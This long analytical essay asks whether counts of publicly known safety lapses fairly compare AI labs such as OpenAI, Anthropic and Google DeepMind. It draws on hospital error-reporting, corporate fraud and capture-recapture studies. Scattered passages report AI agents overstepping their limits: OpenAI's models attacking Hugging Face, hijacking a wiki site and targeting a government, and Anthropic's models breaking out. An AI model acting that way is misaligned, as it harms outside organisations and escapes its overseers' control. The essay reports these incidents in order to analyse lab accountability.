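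The same rule applies to other records. If the public knew of 20 lapses at one lab and two at another, the first lab would have had more in total unless its lapses were at least ten times as likely to become public. Anyone who cites a long list of one lab's failures to argue that it is the most careless is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that the other labs do not keep many more of their failures secret.

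The formula gives averages, but small counts also vary by chance. If two labs had the same number of lapses and the same exposure, seven known episodes would still split five to two or more unevenly about 45% of the time. A five-to-two record would therefore be weak evidence that one lab had more lapses, even if both labs were equally open.

The chance that a lapse becomes public varies within a single lab too, because a chatbot's public behaviour is much harder to hide than a skipped internal test. That chance also grows with time, so the most recent year will tend to look better than it was. News of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, for example, took more than a year to come out.

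### When lapses cause the dissent

Lapses probably come out more often at labs whose employees argue in public, which is a reason to discount the episodes reported there. But those employees may be arguing in public because their lab has been careless, and in that case correcting for dissent can remove a real difference between labs.

Suppose Lab C commits 20 lapses and Lab D commits 10, and half of each lab's lapses become public. The public hears of 10 at Lab C and five at Lab D, and correctly concludes that Lab C is twice as careless. Suppose also that each lapse drives one employee to resign and criticise the company, which gives Lab C 20 public critics and Lab D 10. An analyst who treats the number of critics as a measure of openness would divide reported lapses by critics, get 0.5 for both labs, and wrongly conclude that they are equally careful.

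A lab that recruits many people who already worry about human extinction will probably have more public critics than one that doesn't, even if both take the same precautions. In other cases, ignoring dissent would be a mistake.

A better correction would use something that affects how freely staff can speak but does not depend on how many lapses they have seen. The law where they work is one candidate. Contracts are less suitable, because a company with more to hide has more reason to write strict ones. OpenAI's release of former staff from non-disparagement agreements in May 2024 let them speak more freely from a known date, but it came during a scandal, when many of them had new reasons to be angry.

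### Hospitals that report more errors

Researchers have studied this problem for decades in hospitals, where staff make many errors and colleagues often notice. In a study published in 1996, Amy Edmondson expected better-led units to make fewer mistakes with drugs. She found that they had more detected errors, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a detailed summary of her paper.

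Trained investigators, working independently of Edmondson, spent six months looking for drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff about their units. The investigators tended to find more errors in units where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of the units matched perfectly.

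Nurses under good managers probably admit to more mistakes rather than make more. Edmondson had some evidence for this. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only because somebody volunteered them, but only 0.31, which was not statistically significant, with errors that investigators also found in the charts. A second researcher, who had not seen the error figures, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and this ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

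If all eight units made errors at the same rate, the share that came to light must have varied about tenfold between the highest unit and the lowest. That would be more than enough to reverse a record of five to two. But Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors staff made from the errors that came to light, and eight units is a very small sample. The most useful part of her study for judging AI labs may be the split between errors staff volunteered and errors found in the charts. If one lab looks worse than another on episodes that insiders volunteered, but about the same on episodes that outsiders could find, its insiders are probably more willing to talk.

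*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) used far more data, about 5.9 million reports collected over a decade from 148 hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. Staff file these reports about incidents that harmed a patient or could have done so. For 2011, the researchers compared each trust's reporting rate with other measures of its quality.

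Trusts with more reports did not have higher death rates, after allowing for how ill their patients were (the correlation was −0.01), which suggests that more reports did not mean more danger. The correlation with patients' ratings of their care, 0.09, was also too small to distinguish from chance. Staff filed more reports at trusts that they said encouraged reporting (0.26) and fewer at trusts that they said punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). Howell and colleagues concluded that reporting rates "should not be used to assess hospital safety".

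The link with encouragement is real but weak, so most of the variation between trusts must have other causes. Death rates are also a crude measure of safety, because most hospital deaths are not caused by avoidable errors. Reporting rates could therefore contain some information about safety that this comparison did not detect.

Reports of actual harm may be more informative than the total number of reports, 70% of which concerned incidents that harmed nobody. Trusts with more doctors per bed had fewer reports of harm, and trusts that faced more legal claims had more such reports. This might be because harm reports reflect real harm. Howell and colleagues also suggest that staff may file them when they expect a patient to sue, which would produce the same link with claims.

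The number of reports also rose, from about 67,000 in 2003–2005 to nearly 1.1 million in 2013. This was because more hospitals had joined the system and their staff had got used to reporting, not because English hospitals had become many times more dangerous. A rise in known episodes at AI labs could likewise reflect better reporting, especially now that several labs have let evaluators in and some states require disclosure.

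Even a well-established reporting system can miss most harmful errors. Howell and colleagues cite an earlier study that searched patients' case notes for such errors and found that the English reporting system had picked up only 5% of them. A US government report put the figure at 14% for hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Researchers could calculate these exposure probabilities because they had the case notes, but outsiders have no comparable records for an AI lab.

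Exposure need not vary tenfold between similar organisations, though. The typical English trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions, and the middle half of trusts fell within a range of about two reports, so trusts at opposite ends of that range differed by a factor of only about 1.4. If AI labs differed in exposure that little, a ranking based on five episodes against two would still hold, unless the difference was due to chance. Nobody knows whether labs are more like these trusts or Edmondson's units.

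### Internal reports and leaks

Companies show a similar pattern. The AI Whistleblower Initiative cites a study of internal reports by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They summarized an earlier version, covering the internal reporting systems of more than 900 listed companies, in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). When two companies differed in their use of these systems by one standard deviation (roughly the gap between an average company and one just inside the top sixth), the one with more reports had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year. Over three years it had 6.9% fewer, and its settlements were 20.4% lower in total.

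These differences are modest, and good management may explain both the reports and the smaller number of lawsuits, since companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less. The data also came from NAVEX Global, which provides such systems and gains if employers believe they work.

The hospital studies are a reason to be cautious about ranking labs by their leaks, but they don't show that a lab with many leaks is probably a healthy one. A nurse who reports a near miss is usually doing something routine that the hospital has asked her to do, whereas an employee who gives documents to a newspaper is usually breaking a contract and risking her job, often after an internal complaint has failed. A large number of internal reports suggests that staff trust their managers to respond, while a large number of leaks may mean that they have lost that trust.

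It is also unclear whether internal reports replace external ones. Stubben and Welch found no association between how much a company's staff used its internal reporting system and how many reports they made to regulators. This is some evidence against the plausible idea that good internal channels reduce leaks, but the study did not measure leaks to the press.

Welch and Stubben's later article, *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (2020), found that secondhand reports and reports with few details were especially useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Firsthand reports were more often about minor matters such as a broken thermostat, while secondhand ones more often accused a colleague of something serious. Some people who left out details were waiting to see whether anyone would talk to them.

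Insiders at AI labs have often given thin or secondhand accounts in public. These results are a reason to take such accounts seriously as leads, but not to treat them as established facts. A compliance officer can follow up a vague report by opening the company's files and interviewing people, but a newspaper reader cannot.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Corporate fraud is in some ways a closer parallel to lapses at AI labs, because the people responsible usually want to hide it and the public learns of it only when someone reveals it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. For Enron they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, although the press usually calls an employee, Sherron Watkins,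 the whistleblower.

Companies revealed some of the frauds themselves. Employees were the first source for 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls, accounted for 14.5%. The media and industry regulators each accounted for 13%, auditors for about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7%.

In the wider list of AI episodes, insiders were the first source for 36% of the lapses, and the share would be higher without the lapses that labs announced themselves. The way the list was compiled overrepresents insiders, which explains part of the gap. But one would also expect insiders to matter more for exposing lapses at AI labs than they did for exposing fraud at companies like Enron. Investors cannot short a company whose shares are not listed. Financial auditors do not check whether a lab has tested its models, and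 there is barely any industry regulator with the power to inspect those tests.

The 17% may also be too low, because Dyck and colleagues credited the media when a newspaper named no source. They acknowledge that an employee could have secretly tipped off the reporter. The count of AI episodes has the same problem.

Money made a large difference to whether employees came forward. Under a US law on fraud against the government, a person who supplies relevant information can receive 15–30% of what the government recovers. Such fraud is common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry but 14% in all others. The researchers found no evidence that the legal protections Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect, but their data ended only two years later, so this is not strong evidence that protection is useless.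 Still, California's SB 53 protects insiders at AI labs without offering a reward, so it may lead to fewer disclosures than its supporters hope.

In 82% of cases where the employee who came forward was named, there was a claim that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Dyck and colleagues note that speaking up probably harms people even more, on average, than their cases suggest, because those who expected to suffer most would have kept quiet.

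Their sample omits frauds that nobody caught and those that a company caught so early that the public never heard of them. Likewise, an AI lab with no publicly known lapses may have had lapses that nobody caught, or lapses that it caught so early that they never became public.

### How much fraud stays hidden

To estimate how likely lapses are to be exposed, researchers need something that makes them easier to discover without changing how many there are. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that had approved Enron's accounts. About a fifth of large listed US companies had used Andersen. After the scandal, these companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for problems, and journalists and short sellers searched the same companies for similar fraud.

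The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the companies could not have behaved better in anticipation of the scrutiny. They found no sign, on eight measures covering 1998–2000, that Andersen's clients had been more dishonest to begin with.

Suppose investigators found fraud at 6% of former Andersen clients and 2% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients, then only a third of the fraud at the other companies was exposed. The actual rates varied with the definition of fraud, giving exposure probabilities between 0.29 and 0.52. The researchers' best estimate was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45).

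They then applied the same formula as for Labs A and B. In an average year, about 3.4% of large listed companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that somebody eventually caught. Dividing by 0.33, the normal probability of exposure, gives about 10% committing one, whether or not anyone caught it. Even this is probably too low. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud among Andersen's clients, the normal probability of exposure would be 26%, and the true amount of fraud would be higher.

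Multiplying the known lapses at AI labs by three would not reliably give the true total. Large listed companies have auditors, short sellers and a regulator looking for financial fraud, so it may come to light more often than skipped tests at a lab. But AI labs receive intense press attention for their size. The share of lab lapses that become known could be well above or below a third.

Nothing comparable to Andersen's collapse has happened to AI labs. The closest event may be the scrutiny of OpenAI after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. That scrutiny led to discoveries about OpenAI's monitoring, but it covered one company rather than 353. OpenAI's own failure also caused the scrutiny, so the discoveries are weak evidence about labs in general. A rule that sent evaluators into randomly chosen labs would be much more informative.

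The small number of labs is a problem for every method in these studies. Howell and colleagues could detect a correlation of 0.26 because they had 148 trusts. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine AI companies, and with nine, a correlation would have to be around 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual level. The companies also differ in size, country, products and the laws that apply to them, and nine is too few to adjust for all these differences statistically.

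### Estimating the unseen from two channels

Another method, called capture-recapture, estimates hidden cases from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many patients a disease registry has missed. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites examples including a US cancer registry and tuberculosis in Portugal.

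Suppose journalists discover 12 lapses at a lab and external evaluators discover 10, with six on both lists. The evaluators found six of the journalists' 12, or half. If they were equally good at finding the lapses that the journalists missed, their 10 are about half of all the lapses, so the lab committed about 20. In general, the estimate is the product of the two totals divided by the overlap: 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together, the two groups found 16 different lapses, which leaves about four that neither found.

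This only works if the two groups search independently. Now suppose the lab really committed 40 lapses, of which journalists found 12 and evaluators found 10. If neither group influenced the other, they would on average have three in common. But evaluators may read a news story about a skipped test and ask about it. If such leads raise the overlap from three to six, the formula again gives 20, half the true number.

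At AI labs, a report through one channel often prompts reports through others in this way. The Hugging Face attack led to OpenAI's announcement, then to an outside investigation, and probably encouraged Anthropic to disclose its own break-outs. Some lapses are also easier for everyone to find than others. A dramatic escape by a model may end up on both lists, while a quiet decision to shorten a test may end up on neither. This again makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

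Channels that cover different subjects cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Lawsuits mostly reveal harm to users, while leaks more often reveal what happened inside a company, so the two may hardly overlap even if each misses little of its own subject. If one channel revealed 12 lapses, the other revealed 10, and only two appeared in both, the formula would give a total of 60. Reporters may also lose interest in a lapse that a lab has already announced, which would reduce the overlap further.

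Matching episodes between lists is also harder than matching fish. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the OECD's monitor can split a single incident into several entries when newspapers return to it months later, while the AI Incident Database sometimes treats several related events as one story. The two public databases also define incidents slightly differently. These problems would affect any attempt to use this method with them. If a researcher failed to match two of the six shared lapses, the estimate would rise from 20 to 30. With numbers this small, capture-recapture would be more useful for showing how uncertain the total is than for calculating it.

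### What survives without knowing exposure

These problems cast much less doubt on a claim that a particular lapse happened. OpenAI agrees that it tested GPT-4o for dangerous abilities in a week, and that would still be true if every other lab had tested its models in a day and kept it secret. Selection can mislead the public about a single case only if nobody verifies it. In a company of several thousand people, a few will sincerely misunderstand something they saw, and they may be more likely to complain than colleagues who understood it.

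The number of verified lapses at a lab is also a minimum for the actual number, because secrecy can only hide additional ones. Some important arguments need only this minimum. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, can argue that no lab is careful enough without establishing which is worst. A few verified cases at each lab could support that conclusion if they were serious enough.

A minimum number of failures doesn't give a failure rate, which also depends on how many precautions a lab promised. Suppose one lab promises 1,000 precautions and takes 990 of them, while another promises 50 and takes 40. Each has 10 lapses, but the first fails 1% of the time and the second 20%. Newspapers have little reason to report that a lab ran a test on schedule, so the public learns about failures without learning how many precautions the lab took.

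Databases of AI incidents have the same gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures involving AI agents, warns that its counts "track who publishes". A company with a well-organised disclosure programme becomes more visible, and safeguards that work seldom appear. One independent research site supplied the largest share of the records. The paper therefore states that none of its counts shows how common failures are or how risky a particular company is.

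The number of incidents also depends on a company's size. Allmendinger and colleagues found that OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any of the listed companies they studied except Alphabet, Google's parent. But a company with ten times as many users as its rival would have about ten times as many incidents if their products were equally safe. Incident databases also rely on press coverage, which favours large English-speaking companies. A fair comparison would at least divide incidents by the number of users, and lapses inside a lab by the number of times the lab had to take a precaution.

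Outsiders can already calculate some rates of this kind. They could list every major model a lab has launched and count how many had a safety report on launch day. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be one failure among a known number of Google launches, and the rate would not depend on whether Google's staff were willing to talk.

For precautions that only the lab can see, evaluators could take a random sample of, say, 20 safety decisions from the past year and check whether the lab followed its own rules. If they found two failures, the estimated rate would be 10%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Ten failures in a sample of 100 would narrow the range to about 5–18%. The evaluators would have to choose the sample themselves from a complete list of decisions, because a lab that chose it could leave out decisions it knew had broken the rules.

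## Whether labs with more dissent or looser secrecy look worse

Nobody seems to have audited a random sample of safety decisions at several labs. People who compare labs therefore rely on the public record, in which OpenAI has far more leaks, protest resignations and disputed dismissals than any other lab. Some of them think this makes OpenAI look worse than it is, while others think staff protest at labs where they have reason to.

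### The case that OpenAI gets too much criticism

Some people in the AI safety community have long thought that critics unfairly judge OpenAI more harshly than labs that take the dangers of AI less seriously. Their examples used to be Google Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in 2023, and FAIR, Meta's research lab. OpenAI attracts attention because it builds some of the most capable models, and many of its staff know its critics socially. It also talks publicly about alignment, so people who share that concern expect more of it than of a company that never mentions the subject, and they feel let down when it falls short.

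Lapses at OpenAI are probably more likely to come out because an employee who worries about a rushed safety test has friends who understand why it matters, and a reporter will want the story because readers have heard of the company. Public promises also make lapses easier to notice. OpenAI broke its promise to give the superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but a lab that had promised its safety researchers nothing could give them less without anyone noticing a lapse.

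If we set aside the lapses that insiders revealed, as we can the errors that nurses volunteered in Edmondson's hospital study, OpenAI's total on the wider list falls from 11 to four, while Anthropic's stays at three and xAI's at four. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI were about as careful as Anthropic but had more talkative staff.

One would also expect this if OpenAI were more careless in ways that only insiders can see. The totals also ignore how serious the lapses were. The list has one entry for each lab's break-outs in the summer of 2026, but by October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity", as Nolan reported, and its agents had targeted the Australian government twice. The number of organisations alerted is hard to interpret too, because a lab that never looked for affected organisations would have nobody to alert.

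### The case that dissent is a symptom

People are unlikely to dissent publicly without good reason, because they can have a lot to lose. Kokotajlo risked $2 million, and others have lost their jobs. A well-run lab with talkative staff would probably have public arguments about research and policy. It would be less likely to lose both leaders of its main safety team in the same week, or to have its board remove the chief executive because the directors could not trust what he told them.

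The best support for this view is a comparison with Anthropic, which hires from the same community as OpenAI and whose staff are at least as worried about AI. If worried staff and friends in the safety community were enough to produce public criticism, Anthropic should have had plenty. But according to Nolan, it had largely avoided public rebukes before September 2026.

Contracts don't easily explain the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Both started releasing former staff from non-disparagement clauses in mid-2024, within weeks of each other. Criticism from former staff then grew at OpenAI but hardly at Anthropic. Many people who resigned from Anthropic had probably never signed such a clause, so their silence is more informative than that of OpenAI's former staff.

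However, the two labs may attract different people. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and others, such as John Schulman, later left OpenAI to join them. If people who distrust OpenAI's leaders keep moving to Anthropic, Anthropic will gather staff who trust its leaders, whether or not it is more careful than OpenAI. Somebody who thinks Anthropic is the least bad lab also has a reason to keep quiet about its mistakes, since criticism might help a competitor they think is worse.

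OpenAI could deserve extra criticism even if it has no more lapses than other labs. A company with some of the most capable models can do more damage with each mistake. People who know OpenAI's staff are better placed to scrutinise it than Meta. And if a company talks about its alignment research without admitting the weaknesses, it may give the public false confidence. These are good reasons to watch OpenAI closely, but they don't show that it is more careless.

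### Reporting culture in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares labs on dissent directly, with an indicator called "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record". The indicator covers past whistleblowing cases, restrictive contracts, leaks, departures over safety and what leaders say about internal critics. Reviewers combined it with other indicators in a single grade for each company's governance and accountability, which also covers the company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy it publishes and how good the policy is. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each part.

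| Company | Main matters in the Reporting Culture entry | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gave up non-disparagement clauses in 2024; endorsed SB 53 | B |
| OpenAI | Safety resignations, exit agreements, *A Right to Warn*, Beiermeister's dismissal | C |
| Google DeepMind | Employment disputes and earlier dismissals of staff who raised objections | C− |
| Meta | Enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams | D+ |
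| Alibaba | Dismissal of an employee who had accused her manager of sexual assault | D− |
| xAI | The leak about Project Skippy | F |
| DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai | No recorded incidents, contract disputes or leaks | F |

Companies with more insider episodes on the wider list tended to get better governance grades. The rank correlation across the nine companies is about 0.84, where 1 would mean the two orders matched perfectly. If the reviewers had simply counted disputes, the three companies with none on record would have come top.

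This doesn't mean that dissent improves governance. The companies that publish detailed policies are mostly famous American labs, which reporters also cover most closely, and the wider list wasn't compiled by searching every company equally thoroughly. The institute found almost no whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, so they might have failed regardless of how the reviewers viewed their clean records. An F means that the reviewers found no credible accountability framework, not that they found the company silences its staff.

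The institute's guidance for the indicator treats having few public leaks as good practice, on the assumption that the company is resolving problems internally, although fear can also keep staff quiet. The guidance partly guards against this by asking for an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Such a survey would help show whether staff are quiet because they are content or because they are afraid, but none of the nine entries appears to cite one.

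A list of disputes can be a poor measure of dissent about safety, as Google's entry shows. Only one of its three recent cases concerns AI. In that case, an engineer says Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his claim. In another, a senior sales employee said Google had retaliated after she reported a manager who boasted to clients about his swinger lifestyle. A judge dismissed her claims. In the third, a former Google Cloud director said the company had blacklisted him for reporting his supervisor's misconduct, including frequent drunkenness at work.

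The entry leaves out much larger protests. In early May, a month before the institute stopped collecting evidence, Fortune (2026) reported on the staff letter against the Pentagon deal. Members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind had also voted 98% in favour of a bid to unionise, as part of a campaign to stop the American and Israeli militaries using Google's AI.

The OpenAI entry omits Zoë Hitzig's resignation in February 2026, and the Anthropic entry omits Mrinank Sharma's in the same month. Omitting Sharma's makes Anthropic's recent record look quieter than it was, though one could defend both omissions because Hitzig objected to advertising and Sharma did not give specific reasons.

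Under the guidance, reviewers should also give events from the last 24 months twice the weight of older ones, to reward reform. By June 2026 the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements was just over two years old, so a reviewer who followed the guidance strictly would have halved its weight, even though it remains the most important case of its kind.

### Differences in secrecy

People use "openness" to describe how much a company publishes, how much its employees can see and how freely they can talk. A company can be open in one of these ways and closed in another.

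OpenAI has a reputation for leaks, but it publishes relatively little about its models. For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Among the six companies included in every edition since 2023, Meta fell from first to last between 2023 and 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

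The researchers changed their criteria in 2025, so the falls in score partly reflect harder questions. Rankings within a single year avoid this problem, and in 2025 OpenAI ranked below both Google and Anthropic. OpenAI, the lab with the most leaks, was therefore one of the less transparent labs by this measure. If openness means publishing a lot, it can't explain OpenAI's bad press.

xAI scored only 14, and the researchers found that it shared nothing about its models' risks. Yet it publishes Grok's instructions, which OpenAI, Google and Meta do not do for their own models. Mistral fell from 55 to 18. Both companies failed the Future of Life Institute's index as well, so secrecy does not seem to protect a company from reviewers who look for evidence of good practice. It may still protect a company from newspapers, which need a story.

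Google DeepMind has introduced stricter vetting of its researchers' papers, according to seven current and former scientists cited by the Financial Times in April 2025 (as reported in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals.

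This kind of commercial secrecy could be harmless, or even good for safety, because it slows the spread of powerful techniques. But the lab had also held back research that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Outsiders could have used some of that research to judge both companies.

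In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that DeepMind's British contracts also forbade employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The newspaper examined one contract and interviewed two employees. Nobody has disclosed how many people have such a clause. That summer, the Future of Life Institute had given Google 9 out of 10 for stating that such agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. A company can have both a general ban on criticism and an exception for whistleblowers, but an employee who reads only her contract may not know about the exception.

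OpenAI seems to have given its employees unusually wide access to its secrets. In Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), five people say that staff warned OpenAI's leaders and board, starting before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The staff thought controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), they were concerned about access to code, research documents and internal tools. OpenAI disputed the criticism and said it protects sensitive systems.

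If the five are right, weak security was a lapse that also made other lapses easier to discover, because an employee who can open any document can also leak it. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to change its approach to security. It probably should, since it had just found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. But tighter access would leave fewer employees able to notice a skipped test, so a fall in leaks after such a change would not show that OpenAI had become more careful about anything other than security.

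Much less is known about the Chinese labs. Stanford's researchers put Alibaba and DeepSeek in the bottom half of their 2025 ranking. The Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Chinese rules require AI providers to report certain incidents to the authorities, mainly those involving unlawful content, so the government may know about problems that the public does not. However, these rules are not aimed at catastrophic risks.

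A sexual assault case at Alibaba suggests that employees there might lose their jobs for speaking out. In August 2021 a woman publicly accused her manager and a client after the company ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager, but that November it dismissed her too, accusing her of spreading false information. It also dismissed ten colleagues who had publicised the case internally. The institute cites the Guardian and Deutsche Welle for this, so it may have missed disputes that only Chinese-language media covered.

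### OpenAI before and after May 2024

Comparing a lab with its own past avoids many of these differences, because its location, mission and most of its staff stay the same. For example, OpenAI made it easier for former employees to speak about its past conduct when it released them from non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, without changing the conduct itself.

All 11 of OpenAI's lapses on the wider list became public after Vox published its first report on the exit agreements. But five had already happened by then: the testing of GPT-4 in Bing, the 2023 intrusion, the missing computing power, the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo and the rushed tests of GPT-4o. Sorting the lapses by the date of the news would therefore give the misleading impression that OpenAI had suddenly become careless.

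Those five happened over about a year and a half, and the other six over the next two and a half years. Counted by when they happened, OpenAI's known lapses fell from about 3.3 a year to 2.4. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the numbers are small and older lapses have had longer to come out. But it suggests that much of the apparent deterioration in mid-2024 came from more lapses being exposed.

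Reports from autumn 2026 add one lapse to each period. The security warnings that Reuters described began before 2023. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site in 2026, and the company reportedly knew for months but said nothing until independent researchers revealed it, as Nolan wrote. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

The release from non-disparagement agreements probably explains only part of the rise in exposure. Kokotajlo, who revealed the Bing problem, had never signed one, and some sources for other stories were current employees. The scandal also encouraged staff to speak and made reporters more receptive to them.

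OpenAI's conduct also changed, partly for the worse and partly for the better. It closed the superalignment team in May 2024, reportedly cut the time for safety tests in 2025 and weakened its pledge to pause. But it published a policy for raising concerns and later let evaluators work inside the company. Exposure clearly rose after May 2024, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI became more or less careful overall.

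### Anthropic before and after September 2026

Coxon's resignation ended Anthropic's long run of good publicity, but there is no sign that the company's conduct had just changed. All three of its lapses on the wider list concern events before the resignation. Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause by June, and it announced its models' break-outs that summer. METR published its disagreement about a warning threshold in November, but the disagreement concerned models that Anthropic already had in July.

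The public knew about the weaker pledge and the break-outs before Coxon resigned, and had not learned of either from a dissenting employee. Former staff had rarely criticised Anthropic, but that was poor evidence that it was keeping its promises, since anyone could read about one it had broken.

Much of what Anthropic's staff said in September was not new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that many people treated Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk as a blunder or a marketing ploy, although prominent figures had given similar numbers for years. Geoffrey Hinton had said 10–20%, and Anthropic's chief executive had talked of a 25% chance that AI would go very badly. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, an Anthropic spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about the risks.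 That is fair about the general danger, but Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence was more specific.

The main change was that more people were listening, which affected other labs too. CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) reported that a former Google DeepMind employee also warned that AI could "kill all humans", about a week after Coxon resigned. DeepMind probably did not become much more dangerous in that week. One person's warning makes it easier for the next person to speak and makes newspapers more likely to print what they say, so several warnings close together don't necessarily mean that there were several safety lapses.

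Google DeepMind may soon provide another comparison. Sofia Liguori, who resigned in October 2026 over its military work, told the BBC that she had decided to ignore the lifetime ban on criticism in her contract. Colleagues then checked their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion. Google's new contracts no longer ban criticism after employment, and the company told staff that it did not apply the ban to former employees.

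Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, credits Liguori's resignation with a U-turn by Google. The U-turn was only partial, because the company had not changed existing employees' contracts. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes one employee who told the Washington Post that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

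If more former DeepMind staff criticise the company in 2027, readers should check when the events they describe took place, because some of the company's conduct may also be changing. In August 2026 Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics feared the team would lose access and independence. Later complaints about weak oversight could therefore reflect a real decline, greater freedom to speak, or both.

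### Other explanations, and too few labs to separate them

Size alone could produce large differences in the number of public disputes. Suppose one employee in 10,000 goes public with a dispute with their employer each year. A company with 150,000 employees would have 15 such disputes a year, while a lab with 500 would have one every 20 years. Google's long entry in the index and Mistral's empty one would then be unsurprising, even if both treated their staff equally well.

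Fame and access to reporters also affect how much a lab leaks, so a lab can leak heavily even if few of its employees worry about human extinction. AIWI's list of insider stories has nearly as many about xAI as about OpenAI, although xAI has little connection to the AI safety community and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. xAI's leaks probably owe more to public interest in Elon Musk than to employees' concerns about safety.

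A stated mission may also create dissent. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to benefit humanity, and some people who joined for that reason felt betrayed when it became more commercial. A researcher who joined an ordinary software company for the salary would have less reason to feel betrayed. But Anthropic has a similar mission and also hires from the safety community, and it had much less public dissent before September 2026, so neither can be a sufficient explanation.

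Some warnings have little to do with the lab that the speaker left. City AM's *Ex-Deepmind executive adds to wave of stark AI warnings* reported that Dex Hunter-Torricke, formerly head of communications at Google DeepMind, wrote that "there is no plan". His main concern was that governments were unprepared for AI's effects on jobs. Counting this as dissent about DeepMind's safety practices would make the lab look worse because of a former employee's views on economic policy.

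Researchers would normally separate such explanations statistically, but only five companies have any lapses on the wider list. A model with four explanatory factors and a constant can fit almost any five numbers perfectly, whether or not the factors matter. Size, fame, mission and hiring could therefore seem to explain the differences between the companies, but four other factors could fit the data just as well.

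Comparing five labs can refute some simple rules, because one clear exception is enough. xAI is an exception to the rule that only labs with many safety researchers leak, and Anthropic is an exception to the rule that such labs always face frequent public criticism from their staff. But five labs are too few to measure how much dissent inflates OpenAI's record. OpenAI has 11 known lapses and Anthropic has three, so OpenAI's lapses would have to be at least 3.7 times as likely to become public for it to have committed no more than Anthropic. Such a gap is believable, given how much of OpenAI's record came from insiders, but nobody has measured it.
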